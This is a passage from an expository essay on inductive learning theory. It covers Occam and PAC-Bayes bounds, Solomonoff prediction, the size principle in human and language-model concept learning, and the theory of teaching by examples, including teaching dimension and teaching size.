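The PAC-Bayes bound generalizes the Occam bound to a learner that keeps many hypotheses instead of choosing one. The learner fixes a prior *P* in advance, arrives at new weights *Q* after seeing the examples, and classifies each new case with a hypothesis picked at random according to *Q*. The term *L* ln 2 becomes KL(*Q*‖*P*), the average under *Q* of ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)), which measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. With equal prior weights on the 256 concepts of the eight objects, this term is 8 bits if the learner chooses one concept, but only 4 bits if it keeps equal weights on the 16 that fit the teacher's four labels. The guarantee then covers the average error of the 16. Specifying a neural network's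 millions of numerical settings exactly would take a huge number of bits, but a network often works about as well when its settings change slightly, so researchers use this bound for neural networks.

### A short list or a simple rule

The derivation uses length only to divide up the budget. Any other division would work, as long as the learner fixes it before seeing the examples and the shares add up to at most *d*. The learner must fix it beforehand because anyone who knows the labels can invent a language in which some rule that fits them takes one bit. Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks because the weights can be arbitrary and need not express what anyone believes.

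Shalizi (2010) gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. The learner numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is *m* to the power *m*ᵐ, where *m* is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 100 examples, this leaves 25 rules. If one of them fits every example, its error is at most 6.2% with 95% confidence, which is a better guarantee than a 10-bit rule gets. Yet nearly all of these rules have enormous numbers. The number for *m* = 5 already has 2,185 digits, and most programs numbered that high are very long.

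The proof does not depend on the rules having short descriptions, even though "rule number 5 to the power 5⁵" is one. It would work equally well for 25 rules picked by lottery before the lesson, and those would have short descriptions only in a language with the list built in. The Occam bound is therefore tighter for a learner who commits to a short list, whether or not the rules on it seem simple.

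The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued this point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" learner, which considers only the most complex hypotheses and gets the same guarantee. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because a language may set no limit on their length. But they agree that the proof depends on the number of hypotheses and gives no reason to think simple ones are more likely to be true.

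Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend simplicity on practical grounds. A learner needs a list that contains the true concept, but it does not know which concept that is. Because descriptions have a minimum length, the learner can start with the shortest and add longer ones until the list includes the true concept. They concede that any other whole-number measure with a minimum could play the same role. A measure's usefulness therefore depends on how soon its ranking reaches the true concept.

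Most concepts are far down any ranking. With 20 features, the great majority take about a million bits to describe in any language. For one of these, the bound gives a sample size of about seven million, several times the number of possible objects.

This also explains why the bound does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. If all concepts were equally likely, the labels of 100 different objects would behave like coin tosses, and the probability that some rule of 10 bits or less fitted them all would be at most 1,024/2¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁰. The learner would almost never find such a rule, so it could almost never use the guarantee. Finding one is therefore strong evidence that the labels do not behave like coin tosses.

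### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's method predicts with all programs at once. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines its prior for a string as the probability that a universal computer produces output beginning with that string when fair coin flips supply the program. Short programs contribute more to this probability because fewer flips have to match them.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what a preference for short hypotheses achieves for a learner that sees a sequence of bits and states a probability for each one before it arrives. The learner's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Suppose the learner mixes the predictions of many possible sources, and the true source has weight *w*. The mixture contains *w* times the true source's probabilities, so it gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the true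 source does. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the true source's by at most −log₂ *w*. If the weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity of the source in bits, the excess is at most K bits, however long the sequence gets.

If the source follows a definite rule, the bound limits the number of mistakes. The learner loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so with a 10-bit rule it can guess wrong at most 10 times in total. For a source with some randomness, the bound is usually stated as a limit on the expected sum of the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. This sum is at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 3.5 for a 10-bit source.

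Unlike the Occam bound, this result does not require independent random examples. But it does not limit when the mistakes occur, so a learner may make several of them long after the first few examples.

Many people have taken Solomonoff's theory as a foundation for Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg objects that simplicity plays no essential part in it. The proof works for any weights, and the learner succeeds in the long run because it gives every possible source some weight. One can even define the same family of predictors with biased coin flips instead of fair ones, so that a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone. Solomonoff's weighting does have a smaller error bound for simple sources, which matters when there are few examples. But every weighting has a smaller bound for the sources it favours, and which sources count as simple depends on the programming language.

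The method also has a practical problem, because Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. For any predictor that a computer can run, someone can write a program that works out the predictor's next guess and outputs the bit it considers less likely. The predictor then fails forever on the sequence that this program generates. So no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's does.

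Supporters of Solomonoff's predictor treat it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that every real learning method approximates the predictor for some choice of language, so the advice to approximate it doesn't rule out any method. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Supporters therefore cannot both rely on approximations to make the method usable and appeal to long-run agreement to show that the choice of language is harmless.

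### Whether real concepts are short

These theorems leave open whether the concepts learners face in practice rank high in any language they might use. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do, because real datasets are highly compressible and share enough structure for one simplicity bias to serve many tasks.

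Part of the evidence comes from using trained networks to compress labels. Labels that a network predicts well can be encoded in few bits. On most of the datasets, the encoded labels and the description of the network together took substantially fewer bits than listing the labels directly, which would almost never happen if the labels had been chosen by coin toss.

They also tested the inductive bias of image networks on data it was not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per entry, and trained networks built for photographs to predict the labels. Unlike in a photograph, neighbouring pixels had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well. A bound based on each network's compressed size accounted for most of this success.

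Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of the model than in much smaller ones. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

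Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can replace many specialized ones. They combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on a big dataset, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and big datasets.

This is good evidence about the datasets that people collect and study, but it is weaker as a general justification, because inferring from past datasets to future ones is itself an induction. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also find a simplicity bias in networks, but acknowledge that the razor remains hard to justify without circularity. They note that the philosopher Richard Swinburne, one of its best-known defenders, treats it as a basic principle.

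Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that explanations of modern networks conflate two kinds of simplicity. The classical theorems concern a whole class of hypotheses. If the class is small or inflexible, a hypothesis that fits the examples well will probably fit new cases too, whether or not the world is simple and however complicated the hypotheses in the class are. Conversely, the family of curves sin(*ax*) has only one adjustable number, *a*, but is so flexible that no such guarantee applies to it.

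The classical explanation does not work for large neural networks. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of images with random ones, and the networks still learned the random labels almost perfectly. The networks were therefore not choosing from a short list of hypotheses, yet when trained on the correct labels they also did well on new images. A common explanation is that training picks out a simple function from the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this helps only if simple functions are more often right, which is a substantive assumption about the problems networks are used to solve. In their view, calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes the assumption look like a consequence of the older theorems.

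Goldblum and colleagues calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for individual trained networks, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such bounds do not fill this gap. In their view, a bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the same assumption is still needed. This seems right as a point about explanation, but the guarantee still holds. Anyone can calculate the bound for a given network, and if it is low, the network will probably do well on further data from the same source, whatever makes it compressible.

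Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to support the assumption. One is to suppose that the world as a whole is simple, but they find so general a claim hard to believe. Another is to argue that people make datasets simple by how they collect and classify things. A third is to defend the assumption one field at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, trace the success of image networks to particular statistical patterns in photographs. The bias may then suit some fields better than others. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the preference built into a common type of network is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data. The results of Goldblum and colleagues on tables are compatible with this, because a bias can do much better than chance without being the best one available.

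When a person teaches a concept, preferring short hypotheses relies on an assumption about the teacher more than about the world. People tend to teach rules that they can remember and state, and such rules are probably short in the teacher's vocabulary. It is easier to believe this than to believe that nature is simple, but it helps a learner only if the same rules are short in the learner's vocabulary.

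## Learning from positive examples alone

In the lessons described so far, the teacher labelled both members and non-members of the concept, but people often have to learn from members alone. A child hears adults call various animals "dog", but nobody lists all the animals that are not dogs.

A preference for short descriptions fails badly when the learner sees only positive examples. Suppose the teacher says only that 000 and 011, two of the eight objects, are members. A learner that picks the concept with the fewest features will conclude that all eight are members, because that concept fits both examples and uses no features. Any further member the teacher names will fit it too, so the learner will never have a reason to change its answer.

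E. Mark Gold encountered this problem in the 1960s while studying how a learner could identify a language from its sentences. As *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) recounts, Gold pointed out that a learner who guesses too large a language will never hear a correct sentence that contradicts the guess. He proved that for many classes of infinite languages, no method can be sure of identifying the right one from positive examples alone. This is because, as Muggleton (2023) explains in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, any finite set of sentences fits both the language that allows every sequence and the language that contains only the sentences heard so far. Yet children learn to speak largely from correct sentences, and they tend to ignore corrections to their grammar.

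Gold's result assumes nothing about how the examples were chosen. A learner that knows something about this can treat the choice itself as evidence.

### The size principle

Suppose someone picks each example at random from the members of the concept. If a concept *h* has |*h*| members, each of them has a probability of 1/|*h*| of being the one picked. The probability of *n* independent picks is then

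P(*D* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

if all the examples belong to *h*, and 0 otherwise. Among the concepts that fit, those with fewer members give the examples a higher probability, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, called this the size principle.

Tenenbaum's "number game" shows how it works. A computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player has to judge which other numbers it would produce. Suppose it produces 16, 8, 2 and 64. Picking out one member of a concept takes log₂ |*h*| bits, so the cost of the four examples depends on the concept:

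| Concept | Members | Bits for the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every number | 100 | 26.6 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 22.6 |
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 10.3 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 8.0 |

The examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for four random picks all to be powers of two. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) also count 1 as a power of two, which lowers the ratio to about 2,600 to 1.

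But the examples are (6/5)⁴, or about 2, times as likely under "powers of two except 32" as under "powers of two", and about 5 times as likely under the bare list of the four examples. A learner that used only the likelihood would always choose the bare list and never generalize, so the prior has to prevent this. Specifying which of the six powers is the exception takes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, but leaving out 32 saves only about 1 bit on the examples, so "powers of two" gives the shorter total description. "Even numbers" may well be shorter to describe than "powers of two", but it would have to be more than 12 bits shorter to be preferred.

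A concept's description length and its number of members can vary independently. "Every number" is short and has many members, while "powers of two except 32" is longer and has few. "Powers of two, and also 37" is longer than "powers of two" but has one more member. A learner that sees only positive examples therefore needs both a prior that penalizes long descriptions and a likelihood that penalizes large concepts.

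With both penalties, a learner can discover exceptions that nobody mentions. If the program produced 20 numbers, all of them powers of two and none of them 32, the advantage of "except 32" would grow to 38 to 1. That equals 5.3 bits, which is more than the learner needs to name the exception. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) applies the same reasoning to grammar. The learner adds a restriction when the restriction shortens the encoding of the sentences by more than it lengthens the grammar. Gold's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on making no assumptions about where the examples come from. *Identification of Probabilities* proves that under fairly broad assumptions about sampling, a learner with enough data and computing time can recover from overgeneralization with probability 1.

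### Numbers and rectangles

Padmanabhan and colleagues used number-game judgements from 606 people, who saw one to four examples at a time. For each set of examples, they checked which concept consistent with the examples best matched the majority's answers. The more examples people saw, the more often their answers matched the smallest such concept, although the tendency was weaker than in a Bayesian model built on the size principle.

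Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) looked at the same data in more detail in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. After a single example, people accepted nearby numbers and some distant ones that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of 5. After people saw 10 and 3, their acceptance fell gradually with distance from the examples, but after 70 and 15 they mostly followed a rule. A Bayesian learner behaves similarly if its hypotheses include both rules and intervals, such as "20 to 30", and it averages their predictions, weighted by posterior probability.

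Averaging over hypotheses made the model fit people's answers much better. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different answers, the full model's distance from people was 0.30 to 0.36, depending on how strongly it favoured rules. A version that used only the most probable hypothesis scored 0.60. But a version without the size principle scored 0.33, so these average distances give little support to that principle. The analysis by Padmanabhan and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it tracks how people's answers change as examples accumulate.

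Language models have behaved differently from people. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. When they showed the models only the examples, Llama 3 accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%. GPT-4o favoured small concepts much as people do, but only when the prompt listed the properties of each number or gave worked answers that named a rule.

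More recent models can still settle on a rule too quickly. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Only 2 of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. The size principle supports the people's caution. There are 50 odd numbers but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so the three examples favour the interval over the odd-number rule by 8 to 1. Wu and colleagues chose this case because people and models disagreed sharply, so it is probably not typical.

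Tenenbaum tested the size principle itself with a simpler task. Six people saw dots on a screen and guessed the rectangle the dots came from, which supposedly marked the healthy levels of cholesterol and insulin. Over 216 trials, Tenenbaum varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how far they spread in each direction.

For a learner with no expectations about scale, the size principle makes a definite prediction. If *n* dots span a range *r*, the probability that the rectangle extends at least a distance *d* beyond the last dot on one side is

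(*r* / (*r* + *d*))ⁿ⁻¹

With three dots that span 4 units, this probability falls to one half at about 1.7 units beyond the last dot. With ten dots over the same span, the distance is 0.3 units. People's rectangles followed this pattern, extending further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out and less far when there were more of them. The fit became very close once Tenenbaum gave the model a prior expectation about the size of rectangles. Two rival models failed to reproduce the pattern. One always predicted the smallest rectangle around the dots, so it never extended beyond them. The other left out the size principle and extended the same distance beyond the dots however many there were.

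### Strong and weak sampling

Tenenbaum had told the participants that the dots were random examples from the rectangle. Drawing examples from the concept itself is called strong sampling, and the size principle depends on it. Under weak sampling, objects are chosen independently of the concept, and the learner finds out afterwards whether each one belongs to it.

If the player in the number game suggests 16, 8, 2 and 64, the program answers "yes" each time whether the concept is "even numbers" or "powers of two". Only the prior therefore favors one concept over the other, as with the labels in the eight-object lesson.

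Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, tested whether 15-month-olds are sensitive to this difference. An experimenter took blue balls out of a transparent-fronted box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak. Squeezing it suggested that the infant expected yellow balls to squeak too. Each group had 15 to 17 infants.

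| Balls in the box | How the blue balls came out | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | Experimenter took three | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter took three | 33% (38% in a repeat) |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter took two | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter took one | 82% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three fell out when she shook the box | 76% |

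The size principle explains the first four rows. If the experimenter picks only squeaky balls and only blue ones squeak, she is certain to pick blue. If all the balls squeak, the model in the study gives three blue picks a probability of (4/16)³, or 1 in 64, from the mostly yellow box and (12/16)³, or 42%, from the mostly blue box. Three blue balls from the mostly blue box are therefore weak evidence about whether the yellow ones squeak. When the balls fell out of the box by chance, the infants had no reason to think that squeaking affected which ones came out, and most of them squeezed the yellow ball.

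Seeing more squeezing did not explain the difference. When the experimenter took one blue ball and squeezed it six times, 82% of infants still squeezed the yellow one. Across all eight groups, the predictions of a model that assumed strong sampling had a correlation of 0.92 with the average number of squeezes. The correlation was 0.97 for a model that inferred the sampling process along with the rule, and close to zero for one that always assumed weak sampling.

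Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the model's hypotheses are arbitrary. The model considers two rules for which balls squeak and two ways of choosing the blue ones. Infants might also wonder, for example, how the experimenter chose the yellow ball, and Davis and Marcus count thousands of reasonable models of this kind. Their objection weakens the evidence for this model, but it matters less for the comparison between taking and shaking. The box and the three blue balls were the same in both cases, yet about twice as many infants squeezed the yellow ball after the shaking.

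The evidence from adults is mixed. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for the size principle across diverse datasets. In *Sample selection and inductive generalization* (Lawson and Kalish), adults generalized a property narrowly when the example animals had been selected for having it, and broadly when the animals had been selected for their species and turned out to have it. But *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people did not follow the size principle consistently, even when the instructions made strong sampling explicit. *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) fitted a model to each participant separately and found that most behaved as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, in proportions that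 varied widely between people.

### An algorithm from one example

If "alice" becomes "ECILA", what does "bert" become? Most people would answer "TREB", although a rule that always gives "ECILA" also fits. Counting members does not help here, because a rule for reversing words of any length applies to infinitely many pairs. Muggleton, a computer scientist who had arrived at a version of the size principle independently of Tenenbaum, uses a rule's "generality" instead. This is the probability *g*(*H*) that a randomly chosen case, here a pair of letter sequences, satisfies the rule *H*. After *m* examples, the learner picks the rule that minimizes

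size(*H*) + *m* ln *g*(*H*)

where size(*H*) is the negative natural logarithm of the rule's prior and serves as its description length. A rule that allowed any output for any input would have a generality of 1. Reversing and capitalizing allows only one output per input, so its generality is very low and the second term rewards it.

Muggleton's program DeepLog searches for rules of this kind using a library of 62 basic operations. For "alice", it first found the shortest sequence of operations that produces "ECILA". That sequence takes off a letter, capitalizes it and puts it on a stack, five times. DeepLog then looked for the program with the fewest clauses that does the same, trying more specific programs before more general ones. It found a five-clause program with a loop, which works on words of any length. The whole process took less than a second on a laptop.

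DeepLog also learned a fire escape plan from one route out of a 16-storey building. Its seven-clause program leads to the exit from three different starting positions on any floor. In a third task, it was given only the string "abcdefcdefgh" and inferred a pattern that begins with "ab", repeats "cdef" any number of times and ends with "gh".

Muggleton also proves that the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 times the generality of the target rule. For the word-reversing program, this gives an accuracy above 99.94%. High accuracy is easy to reach here because almost no pair of letter sequences satisfies the rule. A learner that memorized "alice" and "ECILA" and rejected every other pair would be wrong on at most 1 case in 7,740, an accuracy above 99.98%. The programs themselves are better evidence that DeepLog recovered the intended rules, though it found them partly with the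 help of the library, which Muggleton had built up while working on 57 different problems.

### Mistakes about how the examples were drawn

A learner that assumes weak sampling when the examples come from the concept will generalize too broadly. In the number game, if its prior favoured "every number" as the shorter description, it would never switch to "powers of two", however many powers of two it saw.

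The opposite mistake makes a learner generalize too narrowly. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is. The person tries two Victoria Bitters, both at 4.6% alcohol, then a Tooheys New at 4.6% and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. These would be good evidence that beer has between 4% and 5% alcohol if they were four independent draws from all the world's beers. But the second Victoria Bitter adds no information, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same places. The 4% to 5% range leaves out stronger beers such as Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol.

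Repetition can mislead a learner even more in the number game. Suppose the learner sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 five times each and treats them as 20 independent draws. The likelihood then favors the bare list of four numbers over "powers of two" by (6/4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. That is an advantage of 11.7 bits, and specifying which two of the six powers are missing takes only about 4 bits, so the learner will conclude that the concept contains only those four numbers.

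A cautious learner can allow for this by assuming that each example comes from the concept with probability *θ*, and otherwise from the full range of possible cases. In the number game, a concept *h* that fits the examples then gives each one a probability of (1 − *θ*)/100 + *θ*/|*h*|. The four original examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 1,200 to 1 when *θ* is one half, and by about 30 to 1 when *θ* is one tenth. The learner still moves towards the smaller concept, but needs more examples to become equally confident. A teacher who picks especially helpful examples also departs from random sampling, but this can let the learner succeed with fewer examples.

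## Teaching a learner that prefers simple concepts

A teacher who knows how the learner chooses among concepts can often do better than random sampling. If the learner takes the simplest concept that fits the examples, the teacher has to rule out only the other concepts that are at least as simple as the target.

Suppose a learner sees the eight objects with three yes/no features, picks the concept that fits the labels using the fewest features, and gives no answer if several tie. To teach it "the first feature is 0", a teacher needs only two labels: 000 is a member and 100 is not. These objects differ only in the first feature, so no other concept with one feature or none fits both labels. The other 63 concepts that fit all need more features, so the learner does not pick them.

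Teaching the rule "the second and third features match" takes four labels, for example 000 and 011 as members and 001 and 010 as non-members. The four labels in the original lesson also fitted a simpler rule, so a teacher who meant the matching rule could have avoided the misunderstanding by labelling different objects.

In general, the teacher can set the irrelevant features to 0 and label every combination of the relevant ones. This takes one label for a concept with no relevant features, two for one relevant feature, four for two and eight for three. The number of irrelevant features doesn't matter, so "the first feature is 0" takes two labels even when there are 20 features.

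This advantage depends on the teacher choosing simple targets. Most of the 256 concepts on the eight objects need all three features, so a learner that prefers simple concepts needs an average of 7.3 labels across all of them. Searcy and Shafto (2014), in *Learning biases for teaching boolean concepts*, describe a learner that needs only four on average. It assumes that every object is a non-member until the teacher says otherwise, so the teacher labels only the members. They prove that no other fixed order of preference has a lower average. But this learner only memorizes the members, so with 20 features it would need 524,288 labels to learn "the first feature is 0".

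### Teaching dimension

The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that fit that concept and no other. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) defines a biased version for a learner that gives each concept a prior weight. The biased teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that fit that concept and no other concept of equal or higher weight.

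They illustrate the difference with an infinite class of concepts. The table lists the six concepts with the highest prior weights and their labels on seven examples, x₁ to x₇. A label of 1 means the example is a member of the concept. The other concepts share the remaining weight of 0.18.

| Concept | Prior weight | Labels on x₁ to x₇ | Biased teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.30 | 0010110 | 0 |
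| c₂ | 0.25 | 0101110 | 1 |
| c₃ | 0.20 | 1001110 | 1 |
| c₄ | 0.05 | 0000110 | 2 |
| c₅ | 0.01 | 0000010 | 1 |
| c₆ | 0.01 | 0001101 | 1 |

Nobody can teach any of these concepts to a learner without a bias, because infinitely many other concepts fit any finite set of examples. If the learner prefers simple concepts, a teacher of c₄ has to rule out only c₁, c₂ and c₃. Since c₄ differs from c₁ only on x₃, the teacher must include x₃. That example does not rule out c₂ or c₃, but x₄ rules out both, so x₃ and x₄ together are enough.

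The posterior of c₄ starts at 0.05. Labelling x₄ a non-member rules out c₂, c₃ and c₆. If it also removes half the weight of the unlisted concepts, a total weight of 0.45 remains and the posterior of c₄ rises to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. The learner still prefers c₁. Labelling x₃ a non-member rules out c₁. If it also removes two thirds of the remaining unlisted weight, the posterior of c₄ rises to 0.05/0.09, or 0.56 (the paper prints 0.54). The learner now chooses c₄. A third label is not necessary, but labelling x₅ a member rules out c₅ and, if it also removes a third of the remaining unlisted weight, raises the posterior of c₄ to 0.71.

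A concept with a low prior can still be easy to teach. Concept c₅ has only a fifth of the prior of c₄, but it can be taught with one example, because labelling x₅ a non-member rules out the other five concepts in the table.

An infinite class of concepts usually has no upper limit on the number of examples a concept might need, so Hernández-Orallo and Telle study the average, weighted by how often a teacher teaches each concept. Suppose the probability of teaching a concept of complexity *k* is 1/6 × (5/6)ᵏ⁻¹, and such a concept takes at most *k*² examples on average. The overall average is then at most 66, even though some concepts need thousands. If complexity is measured by program length, however, neither the teacher nor the learner can compute what to do. Including running time in the measure makes the learner's task computable, but not the teacher's.

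### Teaching size

Counting examples ignores how long each one is. A program that always prints the same million digits may need only one example, but that example contains a million digits. *The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) therefore measures examples in bits. It defines the teaching size of a concept as the length of the shortest set of examples, called a witness set, from which the learner identifies the concept. A teacher can search through sets in order of length because only finitely many have any given length, whereas infinitely many contain just one example.

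Telle and colleagues tried this with P3, a language that has only seven instructions but can express any computation. A P3 program works on a tape that holds the input, a string of 0s and 1s, with dots on either side. Two instructions move a pointer left or right. Two more change the symbol under the pointer to the next or previous one in the cycle 0, 1, dot. Another prints the symbol under the pointer. The last two are brackets, which repeat the instructions between them until the pointer is on a dot.

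Each example is a pair consisting of an input and the correct output. The learner tries programs from the shortest upwards, in a fixed order among programs of equal length, and takes the first that gives the right output for every pair within a time limit. The teacher fills a "teaching book" by repeating three steps:

1. Take the next set of pairs, in order of size.
2. Find the program that the learner would choose for this set.
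3. If the program is not yet in the book, enter it together with the set.

The first set that leads to a program is thus its smallest witness set. The time limit makes both the teacher and the learner computable. Telle and colleagues prove that, for any time limit, the book eventually includes every function that some program always computes within that limit.

One input-output pair may not be enough to teach a program. For example, left shift moves the first digit of a string to the end, turning 10010 into 00101, and takes 11 instructions. One seven-instruction program skips the first digit, prints the rest and then always prints 0. Another does the same but always prints 1. One of these shorter programs gives the right answer for any single string, because the first digit is either 0 or 1. The teacher therefore needs one string that starts with 0 and another that starts with 1. No program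 shorter than left shift fits both 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101.

The main experiment covered all sets with up to seven digits in total. Telle and colleagues removed contradictory sets, sets with repeated pairs and sets whose outputs were all empty, which left 17,252 sets. These led to 5,062 different programs.

| Pairs in the smallest witness set | Programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 663 |
| 2 | 2,563 |
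| 3 | 1,689 |
| 4 | 147 |

Using more pairs can make the whole set shorter. Teaching one program takes nine digits if the teacher may give only one pair (0000 → 10001), but only four with two pairs (empty string → 01 and 1 → 1). When Telle and colleagues allowed only one pair per set, the learner also found many more programs that just had the required output written into them.

### Whether examples are shorter than the program

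Telle and colleagues then measured both the examples and the programs in bits, using an efficient code for the examples, and built a new book from all example sets of up to 15 bits. The examples almost always took fewer bits than the program. They call this an "extraordinary observation" and argue that it shows why teaching machines by example makes sense, since sending examples can be more efficient than sending the program.

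Much of this result comes from how the book was built. A P3 instruction takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so a program of six instructions takes 16.8 bits. No witness set in the book exceeds 15 bits, so every program with six or more instructions had to be longer than its examples. Only programs with five instructions or fewer could have been shorter than their examples, and few different functions have programs that short. Of the 16,807 possible strings of five instructions, 74% have unmatched brackets, and many others print nothing or do the same as a shorter program. A concept with a short program but a witness set of 50 bits would count against the finding, but the way the book was built excluded such concepts.

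P3 is also a wasteful code, because so many programs compute the same function. Numbering the programs in the order they entered the book would take about as many bits as the examples. The experiment therefore shows that examples can be shorter than P3 programs, but not that they are shorter than the best possible description. It also shows that a few very short pairs can identify any one of thousands of different programs for a learner with the right bias.

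Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, prove a limit on how much examples can save. Anyone who has the examples and the learner's search procedure can reconstruct the concept, so the two together amount to a description of it. For a suitable time limit, this gives

K(*c*) ≤ TS(*c*) + *k*

where TS(*c*) is the teaching size and *k* is roughly the length of a program for the learner. If that program takes 1,000 bits, a concept with a complexity of 5,000 bits needs at least 4,000 bits of examples. For the tiny programs in the teaching book, the bound allows almost anything.

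The converse of the theorem is false, because a simple concept can also need long examples. The rule "even numbers, except 2 to the power 1,000" has a short description. But "even numbers" is shorter and agrees with it on every other number, so the teacher has to show the exception, which has 1,001 binary digits.

### When earlier lessons get in the way

A learner that has mastered one concept can use it as a building block for the next, as DreamCoder does. This can only shorten the shortest description of a new concept, but Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo found that it can increase the teaching size. They call this interposition, because the learner prefers a concept it already knows to the one the teacher wants.

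It can happen even with the eight objects. Call the features a, b and c, and suppose the learner has learned "a differs from b" and now counts it as a single feature, x. Two labels, 000 as a member and 100 as a non-member, used to be enough to teach "a is 0", but now they also fit "x is 0", which is just as simple. The other pairs of objects that differ only in a fail for the same reason, so the teacher needs a third label, such as 010 as a member. But to teach "a differs from b, and c is 1", the teacher used to need all eight labels and now needs only five.

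Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo prove that, for almost any concept, some earlier lesson would have this harmful effect. They prove this by giving the learner a lookup table that agrees with every example short enough to be useful for teaching the concept but is wrong elsewhere. Using the table takes a single instruction, so the learner finds it before the right program. Such a table is artificial, and they note that concepts in a real curriculum usually differ on short inputs. For example, addition and multiplication give the same result for 2 and 2 but different results for 2 and 3.

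The order of lessons can matter. Four concepts can be arranged into a curriculum in 73 ways if the teacher may divide them into independent branches and choose the order within each. The paper also gives a procedure for finding the arrangement with the smallest total teaching size.

### Several descriptions of one concept

A teacher may not know that two formulas or programs express the same concept. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) calls the method behind the P3 book "Eager" because the learner always takes the simplest description that fits. A teacher who wants to convey a longer description of the same concept will search forever for suitable examples, since none can distinguish it from the simplest one.

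Their alternative, "Greedy", gives each description its own witness set. The teacher goes through the sets from smallest to largest and assigns each one to the simplest fitting description that does not yet have a set. Suppose two sets each fit both a simple rule and a more complicated one. An Eager learner infers the simple rule from either set. A Greedy learner infers the simple rule from the smaller set and the complicated one from the larger set, because a teacher who meant the simple rule would have used the smaller set.

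Ferri and colleagues compared the methods on concepts with three yes/no features, using sets of up to five labels.

| Formulas available | Concepts they express | Taught by Eager | Taught by Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256, one for each concept | 256 | 219 | 256 |
| 2,952 | 246 | 170 | 246 |
| 79,158, including reorderings such as "b and a" for "a and b" | 246 | 170 | 189 |
| The same formulas, each listed twice | 246 | 170 | 178 |

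Greedy never taught fewer concepts, although it aims to teach every formula. Its lead was largest, at 76 concepts, with the 2,952 formulas. Adding reorderings cut the lead to 19, and then adding repeats cut it to 8, because there were only 3,488 sets of labels and Greedy used many of them on duplicates. The learner also has to do more work under Greedy, because it must determine which set the teacher would have used for every simpler description.

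### Learners who reason about the teacher

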